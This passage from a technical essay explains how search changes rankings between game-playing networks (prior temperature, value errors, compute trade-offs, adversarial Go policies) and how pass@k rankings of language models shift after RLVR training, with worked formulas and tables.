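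A good prior therefore has to be narrow enough to give the search depth and broad enough to include the right move. Direct play with the policy's top move measures neither, because the score depends only on which move ranks first. A policy that ranks the right move first scores the same whether it gives that move a prior of 0.30 or 0.99, and a policy that ranks it lower scores the same whether the prior is 0.2 or 0.0001.

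### The prior as a pull on the search

*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) gives a more general account of the prior's influence. It shows that the visits in AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also learned chess and shogi, approximate the solution of an optimisation problem. If y(a) is the share of visits that goes to move a, the search approximately chooses the shares to maximise

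Σ y(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σ P(a) · log( P(a) / y(a) )

The first term is the average value of the moves visited. The second, weighted by λ, is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence that penalizes moving away from the prior.

The selection rule leads to the same solution. The search always visits the move with the highest score, and each visit shrinks that move's bonus, so the scores level out at some common number α. Setting Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n) equal to α and solving for the number of visits gives

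y(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a))

where λ is close to c/√N in a long search. A move gets more visits if its prior is high or if its value is close to the best available.

The prior's influence therefore weakens with the square root of the number of visits, so halving it takes four times as many simulations. The result of a short search stays close to the policy, including its mistakes. As the search gets longer, the values come to dominate, and an overconfident prior does less damage as long as no good move has a prior of exactly zero.

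The penalty for ignoring a move is also proportional to that move's prior, so it is large for a move with a prior of 0.3 and almost zero for one with a prior of 0.001. When a strong policy puts nearly all its probability on one move, the search therefore tends to explore the others very little. This is efficient when the policy is right, but when it is wrong, the search gains little over the policy alone.

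For overconfident priors, the formula is too optimistic because it assumes the search already has an accurate value for each move. In the earlier example with a prior of 0.001, the formula gives the right move 81 percent of the visits after 6,300 simulations, when the actual search has only just reached that move for the first time. Most of the harm comes from this delay, and the small prior does little harm once the search has a good estimate of the move's value.

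Anthony and colleagues measured how much a search gains from being able to depart from its policy. With each of six Hex networks, they compared ordinary tree search with a simpler search that used the selection rule only for the first move and drew all later moves from the fixed policy. Each search ran 800 simulations. Tree search got the higher rating every time, by between 27 and 146 Elo points, although the smallest difference could be due to chance.

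Three of the networks came from the start, middle and end of one training run. Tree search added 481 points to the earliest network's rating, 244 to the middle one's and 171 to the last one's. A better network leaves less for the search to correct, so search may narrow the gap between networks even when it preserves their order. Each network had a separate tournament and rating scale, so these results can't show whether search would reverse the order of any two.

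### Flattening an overconfident prior

The simplest fix is to flatten the prior before the search uses it. A *prior temperature* T replaces each probability P with P^(1/T) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature above 1 moves probability from the most likely moves to the others, and a temperature below 1 does the opposite. *Announcing AlphaZero.jl*, a post on a programming forum, distinguishes this setting in Leela Chess Zero from a second temperature, which controls how randomly the program picks its move after the search.

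Leela Chess Zero used a prior temperature of 1.406 in the final of season 24 of TCEC, a chess engine championship. In the two-move example, this temperature raises a prior of 0.001 to 0.0073, so the move gets its first visit after about 290 simulations instead of about 6,300. It raises a prior of 0.05 to 0.11, so the first visit comes after 10 simulations instead of 25.

Raising the exploration constant c helps less. Doubling it to 3 cuts the 6,300 simulations only to about 2,700, because it also doubles the favourite's bonus. With a very large c, the values no longer matter and the search visits moves in proportion to their priors, so a move with a prior of 0.001 is still first visited only after about 1,000 simulations.

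Temperature also has a drawback, because it raises the probability of neglected bad moves along with neglected good ones. Suppose the policy gives one of 250 moves a prior of 0.9 and the other 249 share the remaining 0.1 equally. Leela's temperature would raise their combined share to about half. Temperature also never changes the order of the moves, so it helps most when the policy ranks the right move near the top but gives it too little probability.

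Other programs use different values. KataGo applies a temperature of 1.03 at the root of the tree, which has little effect on a single search and is meant to stabilise training. AlphaGo used 0.67, which Silver and colleagues call a temperature but write as an exponent on the probabilities. That exponent flattens the prior about as much as a conventional temperature of 1.5 would, whereas a conventional temperature of 0.67 would sharpen it. These values are developers' choices and don't show how much playing strength each setting adds.

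During training, programs also add random noise to the prior. KataGo and the programs by Anthony and colleagues mix 75 percent of the policy's probabilities with 25 percent noise at the root, and most of the noise goes to a few randomly chosen moves. If a move with a prior of 0.001 gets 0.2 of the noise, its prior rises to about 0.05. This rarely happens to a given move in a given search, but training includes so many searches that the program occasionally finds a good move it had ruled out, and the policy can then learn from the result.

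### Training goals that sharpen a policy

How concentrated a policy becomes depends partly on its training objective. The standard measure of spread is entropy, −Σ P(a) · log P(a), which is zero when one move has all the probability and highest when all moves are equally likely. AlphaGo Zero's policy learned to match how often its own search visited each move. Some of those visits were only exploratory, so a policy trained this way learns to spread its probability across more moves.

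*Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2019) compared this goal with one that removes the incentive to explore. The new method uses the search's value estimates instead of its visit counts, and rewards the policy for choosing a move from which a tree search would go on to do well. Soemers and colleagues wanted policies from which people could extract clear strategies, so they considered exploration undesirable.

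They trained both kinds of policy on a range of board games, including Othello, Connect 4 and Hex. Policies trained with the new goal were consistently stronger in direct play, in many games by a wide margin. These policies also tended to have much lower entropy, while the imitation policies often had higher entropy than the searches they were trained to copy.

Inside a search, the stronger policies lost their advantage. On eight of ten boards, the search won more games against a basic tree search when imitation policies played out the simulations than when the stronger policies did. Results were equal on the other two. In Gomoku, the search won 28 percent of games with the imitation policy and 18 percent with the stronger one. In Knightthrough, it won 76.5 percent and 63 percent. The uncertainty intervals overlap on most of the other boards.

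However, this reversal concerns simulation policies. Both versions of the search used an imitation policy as their prior, so Soemers and colleagues did not test whether the sharper policy would also be a worse prior. Their experiment does support the first half of the explanation for AlphaGo's result, that changing the training goal can make a policy both stronger in direct play and narrower.

### A chess network tuned for play without search

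*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) examines this narrowing in much more detail. The researchers started with one of Leela's networks, which had learned to imitate the visit counts of a tree search, and fine-tuned it to play chess without search. The network played against itself for 2,000 training steps and learned from its own value estimates and the game results.

They trained several versions that differed in how they discouraged the policy from collapsing onto a few moves. One had no such restraint, and another had an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over all legal moves. Two others penalised KL divergence from the original network, one in the forward direction and the other in the reverse. The *forward* penalty becomes very large if the new policy gives almost no probability to a move that the original gave a high probability.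 The *reverse* penalty mainly punishes the policy for playing moves that the original gave a low probability, so it lets the policy concentrate on one of the original's high-probability moves. AlphaZero's search objective also uses the forward direction, with the prior in place of the original network.

Besides ratings, Miłosz and colleagues measured performance on positions with a forced checkmate. They checked whether the policy's top moves solved the position and computed the probability that sampling every move from the policy would produce the whole solution.

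| Version | Rating change | Mates in four solved by top moves | Chance of drawing a full mate in four | Chance of drawing a full mate in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0 | 77.2% | 0.344 | 0.161 |
| No restraint | +9.8 | 79.2% | 0.107 | 0.011 |
| Entropy bonus | −5.8 | 81.6% | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| Reverse penalty | +16.2 | 81.3% | 0.370 | 0.126 |
| Forward penalty | +11.7 | 81.4% | 0.411 | 0.169 |

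The ratings have a margin of about 8 points either way and come from one training run per version, so the small differences between them mean little. The version without restraint was only 0.07 times as likely as the original to sample a full mate-in-five solution, even though it looks at least as good by its rating and top moves. With the forward penalty, the chance stayed slightly above the original's.

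These chances are geometric means, which a few near-zero values can pull down sharply, so they are useful for detecting overconfidence. On the hardest puzzles, training without restraint raised the ordinary average chance of drawing the solution from 0.30 to 0.60 but cut the geometric mean from 0.20 to 0.01. After this training, the network gave the solution a probability near one in some puzzles and near zero in others.

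The same collapse appeared in the opening. Miłosz and colleagues counted how many different four-move sequences it took to cover 95 percent of what each policy would play from the initial position. The count was about 22,000 for the original network, 1,400 for the version trained with the forward penalty, 700 for the version with the reverse penalty, and one for the version trained without a penalty.

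The self-play version trained with an entropy bonus had the opposite fault. Its top moves solved more puzzles than those of any other self-play version, but it gave so much probability to other moves that its chance of sampling even a mate in one fell from 0.915 to 0.399. A search would find such a mate immediately, but spreading probability this way in every position would make the search tree wider and shallower.

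Miłosz and colleagues ran all their games and tests without search, so the effect of these changes on a search can only be inferred. The worked example suggests that the version without restraint would search deeply along its preferred lines and miss some combinations that the original would find with the same budget. Applying a temperature to the prior might partly correct this. The fine-tuning also changed the network's value estimates, which could help or hurt the search.

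The original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 of about 232,000 puzzle positions. It ranked the solution second in 71 percent of these, and gave it a probability below 0.05 in only 390, or 6 percent. All 6,840 are failures in direct play, but in most of them a search would look at the right move early. In one example, the solution was the network's fifth choice, with a probability of 0.1. The network's value estimate gave the solution an expected score of 94 percent, compared with 61 percent for the network's preferred move, so a search would have revealed the difference by visiting the solution once.

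Fine-tuning had a similar limit. The two versions with penalties learned to solve about 41 percent of the failed positions where the original had given the solution a probability above 0.3, and none of the 390 where that probability was below 0.05. Self-play can reinforce only the moves it tries, so both training and search have trouble recovering a move to which the policy gives almost no probability.

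Even without a search, the choice of test affects which network looks stronger. Miłosz and colleagues also fine-tuned the original network directly on puzzle solutions. The share of puzzles it solved rose from 93.9 to 96.8 percent, the largest tactical gain in the study, but its rating fell by 258 points. The fine-tuning used a fixed collection of puzzles, while the network's own games involved other kinds of positions.

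How a network chooses moves from its probabilities also affects its strength. The self-play versions and the original were within about 30 rating points of one another when each played its top move, but their ratings spread over about 670 points when they sampled moves from their probabilities. The more concentrated policies generally did better under sampling because they made fewer random mistakes. Lowering the sampling temperature raised the original network's rating by 361 points without changing its weights.

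AlphaGo's networks also sampled their moves in the match that the reinforcement-learning network clearly won. Some of its margin may therefore reflect a more concentrated policy rather than better knowledge of Go. Concentration helps a policy that samples its moves, and it may have made the same network a worse prior. A match in which both networks played their top moves would help separate the two effects, but Silver and colleagues report only the match with sampled moves.

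## Value estimates, network size and search budget

A search uses the prior to choose which moves to explore and the value estimates to judge them. In most experiments that run several networks in the same search, the network that is stronger on its own remains stronger. The exceptions occur when the search repeats a value error instead of correcting it, or when the more accurate network takes so long to evaluate each position that the search covers too few of them.

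### Networks that keep their order

In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, Tesauro and Galperin (1996) added the same kind of simple search to six backgammon programs. For each legal move, the search simulated many games with the original program choosing the moves for both sides, then picked the move with the best average result. The two largest networks were too slow to simulate complete games, so their simulations stopped after 7 or 11 moves and used the network's own value estimate of the position reached.

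Tesauro and Galperin graded the players on about 800 positions in which TD-Gammon, a very strong backgammon network, had played out every legal move many times. The loss is the average number of points a player gives away per move.

| Base player | Loss alone | Loss with search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 times |
| Simple network with added noise | 0.0665 | 0.0175 | 3.8 times |
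| Simple network | 0.0400 | 0.0124 | 3.2 times |
| Simple network with extra features | 0.0291 | 0.0075 | 3.9 times |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 0.0152 | 0.0032 | 4.8 times |
| TD-Gammon, 80 hidden units | 0.0120 | 0.0018 | 6.6 times |

The players rank in the same order in both columns, and the stronger ones tended to gain proportionally more. The last row probably makes TD-Gammon look better than it is, since the same network produced the data used for grading.

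Search can still shrink a lead until it is hard to detect. In full games against TD-Gammon playing without look-ahead, the simple network lost 0.52 points per game and its noisy version lost 0.65. With search, they lost 0.01 and 0.02, each with a standard error of about 0.02.

Stronger simulation policies often did worse in Go but not in backgammon, and the dice may be part of the reason. Dice rolls make every simulated game different even if the player always chooses the move it rates highest, whereas a Go program has to add randomness to its policy to get that variety. Given enough simulations, this kind of search is guaranteed in theory to improve on its base player, but that does not imply that the better of two base players will still be better when both use search.

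Chess endgames allow a stricter test, because *tablebases* list the result of perfect play for every position with few pieces. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested two versions of Leela's network on all non-trivial positions with three or four pieces. The weak version had started from random weights and received only 60 updates. Its self-play rating was 1,717, compared with 3,062 for the strong version. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

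| Endgame | Weak, alone | Weak, 400 simulations | Strong, alone | Strong, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against pawn | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 |
| Queen against queen | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |

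The strong network made fewer mistakes than the weak one in all six endgames, both with and without search. With one pawn each, it made 23 times fewer mistakes without search and 99 times fewer with it, but the gap in error rate across the 4.7 million positions fell from 9.6 percentage points to 0.9. With queen against rook, the weak network with search made slightly fewer mistakes than the strong one without it, so giving search only to the weak network would have made it look better.

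Two networks this far apart in strength are likely to keep their order when search is added. Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared two engines that are much closer. Stockfish is a leading chess engine that combines a small, fast evaluation network with a conventional search. On four sets of endgame positions, Leela made fewer mistakes than Stockfish both without search and when each engine searched 400 positions, though the gap was narrower with search. Sadmine and colleagues chose those four sets because the engines differed clearly on them, which made a reversal less likely. Stockfish did better without search in most of the five-piece endgames, but they did not repeat that comparison with search.

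### When the policy is right and the search is wrong

Search can also override a policy's correct choice. Haque and colleagues describe a position in which a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The policy slightly preferred the pawn move (probability 0.356 against 0.348), but the value estimates favoured the king move (0.146 against 0.105), and the search still chose the king move after 1,600 simulations. At about 2,200 simulations, the tree was deep enough to confirm the win, and the pawn move's average value jumped. The program played the pawn move from 2,700 simulations onwards.

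Leela's policy and value estimates can disagree like this because they learn from different data. Sandmann and colleagues explain that the policy learns to match the visit counts of earlier searches, while the value estimate learns to predict game results. The policy may therefore have learned from searches deep enough to find similar wins.

A longer search can at first make such a mistake worse. Suppose these two moves are the only options, their values stay fixed, and the exploration constant is 1.5. The earlier formula for visit shares then gives the king move 56 percent of visits after 100 simulations, 62 percent after 400 and 71 percent after 1,600. The prior's influence fades as the search continues, so wrong values pull the search away from a correct policy until it reaches positions that reveal the error.

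Two other positions show how much the value estimate matters. In one, the policy gave a drawing queen move a slightly higher probability (0.107) than a winning one (0.097), but the value estimate was much lower for the drawing move (0.007) than for the winning one (0.348). The search corrected the policy after a few simulations. In the other, both the policy and the value estimate favoured a king move that only draws, and the search took about 12,000 simulations to switch to another move.

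Such failures were rare, and more search reduced mistakes overall. In the queen-against-rook endgame, 400 simulations with the strong network corrected every policy mistake in positions where the forced result was close. The remaining mistakes were all in positions where the forced result was many moves away.

### AlphaGo's two ways of judging a position

AlphaGo's reinforcement-learning policy was a worse prior than the imitation policy, but it led to better value estimates. Silver and colleagues trained a value network for each policy to predict the results of games the policy played against itself, and AlphaGo did better with the network from the reinforcement-learning policy. The article gives no figures for this comparison either. The result makes sense because a prior needs to include good alternatives, while a value estimate needs to predict the result of good play, and games between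 stronger players are usually better evidence of how good play turns out.

The value network's accuracy also depended on its training data. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so a network trained on complete games memorised the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues then generated 30 million games and took one position from each, which raised the training error to 0.226 but lowered the error on new games to 0.234.

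AlphaGo also judged positions by simulating games with a fast, weak policy. On positions from expert games, the value network predicted the result more accurately than the average of 100 such simulations. But in a tournament with five seconds per move, using the value network instead of simulations did not always lead to stronger play. The ratings below are in Elo points.

| Method of evaluation | Policy network as prior | Simple pattern policy as prior |
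|---|---|---|
| Value network only | 2,177 | 1,655 |
| Simulated games only | 2,416 | 1,457 |
| Both, with equal weight | 2,890 | 2,077 |

With the policy network as prior, the version that only simulated games was rated 239 points above the version that only used the value network. It won 61 percent of their direct games, with a 95 percent interval from 52 to 69. With the simple prior, the order reversed. The value network version won 78 percent of those direct games, but this result is less certain because the interval runs from 45 to 94.

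Speed may explain part of this, since the versions used their processors differently and could evaluate different numbers of positions in five seconds. The kind of error may also matter. A search averages out much of the random error in its simulated games, but a value network probably misjudges similar positions in similar ways, and a search mostly compares similar positions.

The combination beat both methods by a wide margin. Silver and colleagues suggest that the two complement each other, because the value network approximates games between strong players, while the simulations score games between weak players exactly. If two unbiased estimates have typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the squared error of their average is

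(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂) / 4

With errors of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 0.79, which is better than the 1 for the more accurate estimate alone. With a correlation of 0.9 it is 1.15, so adding the weaker estimate makes the result worse. An evaluator's usefulness therefore depends on what the search combines it with, so a test of the evaluator alone can't measure it.

### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

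Dana Nau showed around 1980 that deeper search can make decisions worse in some artificial games. He called the effect *game-tree pathology*.

In a small example of how this happens, each position offers two moves, and whether a position is won or lost is independent of the positions beside it. About 38 percent of positions are lost for the player to move, which is the share that stays constant from one level of the tree to the next. The evaluator is wrong about the winner in 5 percent of positions, at random. The search looks a fixed number of moves ahead, evaluates the positions it reaches, and works backwards on the assumption that each player picks the best option.

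| Moves ahead | Chance of naming the wrong winner |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 7.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% |
| 6 | 14.9% |

The evaluator's errors grow because each player takes the move that looks best. A losing position has no winning moves, so if the evaluator wrongly scores one move as a win, the whole position looks won. A deeper search gives the evaluator more chances to make this error.

Most real games don't meet these conditions, because neighbouring positions usually have the same winner. If Black wins every position in the tree, the same evaluator's error rate falls from 5 percent to 1 percent or less after two moves. Black needs only one correctly judged move to keep the win, so the search goes wrong only if several errors coincide. The search also benefits if the evaluator becomes more accurate towards the end of the game. In the artificial game, errors grow by about half every two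 moves, so this growth disappears if the evaluator's error rate falls by more than about a third every two moves.

The pattern of errors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose evaluator A misjudges 5 percent of positions, and whenever it misjudges one, it also misjudges every position that can follow. Evaluator B misjudges 8 percent at random, so A is more accurate without search. Where neighbouring positions share a winner, looking two moves ahead cuts B's error rate to 2.4 percent or less. It leaves A's at 5 percent, because from a misjudged position the search reaches only other misjudged positions. Monte Carlo tree search averages results instead of taking the best one, but averaging also favours an evaluator whose errors are scattered.

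### Equal searches or equal time

In the chess endgame tests, both sides searched the same number of positions. A larger network is often more accurate but slower, so the players' ranking can depend on whether they search the same number of positions or search for the same amount of time.

AlphaGo's policy network predicted 57 percent of human moves, compared with 24 percent for its fast simulation policy, but it was far too slow to play out the simulations. It needed 3 milliseconds to choose a move, 1,500 times as long as the fast policy's 2 microseconds. In that time, one processor thread could play about three complete simulated games from an empty board with the fast policy.

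The same trade-off appears between networks of different sizes. Silver and colleagues varied the number of filters, which sets the network's width, and also tried averaging the network's output over several rotations and reflections of the board. Each version played against the standard network, again directly and as the prior in AlphaGo's search.

| Network | Time per evaluation | Wins in direct play | Wins in search |
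|---|---|---|---|
| 128 filters | 2.8 ms | 36% | 53% |
| 192 filters (standard) | 4.8 ms | 50% | 50% |
| 256 filters | 7.1 ms | 67% | 55% |
| 256 filters, 2 orientations | 13.9 ms | 67% | 38% |
| 256 filters, 4 orientations | 27.6 ms | 69% | 14% |
| 256 filters, 8 orientations | 55.3 ms | 69% | 5% |

The last version tied for the best result in direct play but was by far the worst in search. The smallest network lost clearly in direct play but was about level in search, at 53 percent. Silver and colleagues don't report how many games they played, so that figure may be due to chance.

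How much stronger does a slow network have to be? If it takes k times as long per position, it gives up log₂ k doublings of the search. At equal time it wins only if its lead at equal searches is larger than

g · log₂ k

where g is the number of Elo points that one doubling is worth. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured a single network at several budgets, from which g follows.

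| Searches per move | Rating | Gain per doubling since the previous row | Lead needed by a network 8 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,456 | | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 | about 420 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 | about 170 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 | about 120 |

Extra search adds less strength when there is already a lot of it, so the best network size increases with thinking time. The ratings are rough because each comes from 100 games. The two largest searches also evaluated several positions in parallel, which saves time but reduces strength somewhat.

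Braun also trained small networks to imitate a larger one and played them against it. One student was 176 Elo points behind when both ran 25 searches per move. When the student ran 58 searches to the larger network's 25, which equalized computing time, it was 38 points behind. At 250 searches each, the gap was 258 points, so extra search helped the larger network more. The gap did not keep growing in later tests with another student, which was 417 points behind at 10,000 searches and 378 behind at 100,000, a difference well within the uncertainty.

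Equal compute can mean equal network arithmetic or equal running time, and the choice can change the result. A student with about a thirteenth of its teacher's parameters matched the teacher's 64-search strength when it got 850 searches, the number that equal arithmetic would allow. Equal running time allowed only 186, because managing the tree and moving data also take time, and with 186 searches the student was 166 points behind.

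In backgammon, the larger network also played better in less time. TD-Gammon lost 0.0027 points per move at 18 seconds per decision, while the network with 10 hidden units lost 0.0032 at 25 seconds.

In NoGo, a game related to Go, Lan and colleagues compared a small network with one that takes about eight times as much computation to run. Given equal computation, the small network averaged 277 Elo points above a reference program and the large one 309. At its best budget, the small network reached 323 and the large one 472.

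Lan and colleagues then used both networks in one search, with the small network exploring quickly and the large one evaluating the positions that the small one had visited most. With the same total computing, this combination averaged 418. Replacing the small network with an even smaller and clearly weaker one gave about the same result at the same number of simulations. They conclude that the search gained more from the extra look-ahead than from the quality of the small network. So a component's standalone strength can matter little if another component compensates for its weaknesses.

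More training compute can also replace search compute. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) trained networks of many sizes to play Hex and found that a network with ten times the training compute needed about a fifteenth of the search compute to play equally well. At that rate, a network with a tenth of the training compute can match the better-trained one if it gets about fifteen times as much search compute, and beat it if it gets more.

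### Leela's networks alone and in matches

Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress*, from February 2024, gives ratings for several generations of networks that play their policy's top move. The ratings are relative to T78, the project's strongest network of the older, convolutional type. The BT networks are transformers.

| Network | Billions of operations per position | Policy rating |
|---|---|---|
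| T78 | 12.5 | 0 |
| BT1 | 5.6 | +13 |
| BT2 | 4.0 | +123 |
| BT3 | 4.2 | +179 |
| BT4 | 7.6 | +270 |

BT4 is stronger than T78 and needs fewer operations, so there is no trade-off between the two. Choosing between BT3 and BT4 is harder, because BT4 is 91 points stronger but needs 1.8 times as many operations, or 0.87 of a doubling. Based on the gains in Braun's table, BT4 would lose about 120 points from the extra operations in a search of a few hundred positions and about 40 in a search of tens of thousands. If its 91-point lead stayed the same under search, BT3 would be better for very fast games and BT4 for long ones. This is a rough guide, because the gains come from a different network and operations are an imperfect measure of speed.

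Leela Chess Zero's own advice fits this estimate. *Best Networks* recommends the largest network that a user's hardware can run, and lists a version of BT4 as the network the project uses in engine competitions.

Independent match results are less clear. For the list *Lc0 or other GPU-Neural Nets versus Stockfish 15.1 testing*, a private tester runs 1,000 timed games between each network and Stockfish. In March 2024, the highest-ranked Leela network was T3-2815, ahead of the BT4 versions. But the margin of error was about 15 points, and the developers' table has no policy rating for T3, so this does not establish that the networks' ranking reverses between standalone play and search.

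A policy rating also doesn't measure the value estimates, which a search depends on. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* reports that, on chess puzzles, choosing the move with the best value was typically about 150 Elo points stronger than choosing the move the policy ranked highest. It was also slower, because the network had to evaluate the position after every legal move.

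Comparing different engines at the same number of positions per move can be even more misleading. In *Leela vs Stockfish*, a post on Leela's forum, Mike (2019) limited Leela to one position per move. Leela won all 55 games against Stockfish 10 under the same limit, and scored 91.5 percent when Stockfish could look at 750 positions per move. But Stockfish spends far less computation on each position, and it came out ahead in the private tester's timed matches. There, the newer Stockfish 15.1 scored 56.9 percent over 25,000 games against neural-network engines, most or all of them Leela's, with half their thinking time.

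### Blind spots that search does not repair

Average results can also hide positions that a network consistently misjudges. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) looked for such positions by training a program only to beat KataGo. The program won more than 97 percent of its games, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

The attacking program is weak enough at Go that human amateurs can beat it. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then captures the ring. KataGo's value estimates rate the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. No single rating could predict all three results, because KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo.

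More search made the attack less successful but did not stop it. Search corrects a value estimate by reaching later positions that the network evaluates more accurately. In this attack, the network also misevaluates the later positions, so search can do little to correct the estimate until it reaches the capture. Evaluator A has the same error pattern.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to train KataGo on hand-made positions containing the attack. The second was to train it over several rounds against new attackers, and the third was to replace its convolutional network with a transformer. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new variants of the same ring.

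## How rankings change between one attempt and many

Repeated sampling is a much simpler scaffold than tree search, and pass@k measures how well a language model does under it when a perfect selector picks from the samples. Even then, the model that does better on a single attempt can do worse when both are sampled many times.

### The mathematics of many attempts

Let p be the chance that one attempt solves a particular problem. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so over a set of problems

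pass@k = 1 − mean of (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 alone doesn't determine pass@k, because pass@k also depends on how a model's chance of success varies across problems. With independent attempts, the chance of failing a problem k times in a row is its single-attempt failure probability raised to the kth power. Pass@k subtracts this from 1 for each problem and then averages the results. Suppose model A solves every problem with probability 0.3, while model B solves half of the problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the rest. Model B has the higher pass@1, 0.45 to 0.30, but model A has the higher pass@10, about 0.97 to 0.50.

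| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.495 |
| 4 | 0.760 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.500 |

B leads at one attempt, but A is already ahead at two. For two attempts, the formula simplifies to

pass@2 = 1 − (1 − m)² − v

where m is the mean of p over the problems and v is its variance. B's higher mean is worth 0.19 here, but its variance costs 0.20. More attempts bring in further features of the distribution, so a model's pass@k depends on how its success is spread over problems as well as on the average.

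When k is large, the ranking of models depends mainly on the hardest problems. A problem that a model solves with probability p = 1/k per attempt has about a 63 percent chance of being solved in k attempts. That chance is nearly 100 percent if p is ten times larger and about 10 percent if p is ten times smaller. At 256 attempts, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore has almost no effect, while lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 cuts the chance of a solution from 92 to 2.5 percent.

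If one model is at least as good as another on every problem, it can't fall behind at any k. Otherwise, the number of possible reversals depends on F(u), the share of problems on which a model's success rate is at most u. The lead of A over B is

D(k) = k ∫ (1 − u)^(k−1) · [F_B(u) − F_A(u)] du

with u running from 0 to 1. As k grows, the factor (1 − u)^(k−1) shifts the weight towards problems with low success rates. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, and Yang (2026), in *When pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, independently proved that the two pass@k curves can cross at most as often as the two distributions do. In the example, the distributions cross once, so A never loses its lead again. More complicated distributions allow more crossings, and Liu constructed cases with up to six.

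In practice p is unknown. Evaluators draw n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k for that problem as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, the estimate for three attempts is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 straight into the first formula gives 0.49. This shortcut is too low on average, because overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The estimate based on choices has no such bias, but it needs at least k answers per problem.

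### Base models that overtake their trained versions

RLVR draws answers from a model, checks them automatically and makes the correct ones more likely. It usually raises pass@1. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how it affects pass@k by comparing models before and after RLVR on six sets of maths problems. They used mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and gave both versions the same prompts and sampling settings.

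Yue and colleagues found that the trained models led with few attempts, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Two other trained models, known for strong results on a hard mathematics competition, started with a lead of up to 30 points and still lost it. The same pattern appeared in programming and in problems with images.

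Training had made the models more like model B. After RLVR, the model solved more problems almost every time and fewer only occasionally, but there were also more that it never solved. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 kept falling, so a developer who watched only pass@1 would have seen steady progress.

Yue and colleagues tested several ways to avoid the loss. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's helped a little but did not eliminate the loss. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results. Drawing 32 answers per training problem instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly. Adding a small penalty for departing from the base model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse.

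By contrast, a distilled model, which had learned from the written solutions of a stronger model, scored well above its base model over the whole pass@k curve. Training can therefore improve results at one attempt without worsening them at many, at least when it brings in solutions from outside the model.

They concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more often and adds no new ones. The rankings alone don't establish this, and part of the other evidence is thin. For example, to show that the base model could have produced the trained model's answers, they measured the probability the base model assigned to those answers on only two problems. Choosing a model for repeated sampling doesn't require knowing whether RLVR adds new solutions.

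### Lucky guesses and longer training

One reply is that pass@k counts correct guesses as solutions, because in mathematics a checker usually tests only the final answer. A model that cannot solve a problem but can narrow the answer down to 50 numbers will guess right 2 percent of the time, which gives it a pass@128 of 0.92. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They argue that RLVR implicitly rewards correct reasoning, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

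Guessing probably explains only part of the pattern. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the harder competition problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the reversal also appeared in programming tasks, where a program is unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck.

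The right metric depends on the scaffold's checker. Ordinary pass@k is appropriate if the checker compares only final answers, as an automatic grader does, because lucky guesses then count in practice. Lucky guesses don't count if a proof checker examines every step.

Another reply is that the training was too short. ProRL, a 2025 paper on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, argued that long training across diverse domains does expand the set of problems a model can solve. Yang later included the ProRL model in a new test of whether such crossings are real.

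### Why two crossing curves prove little

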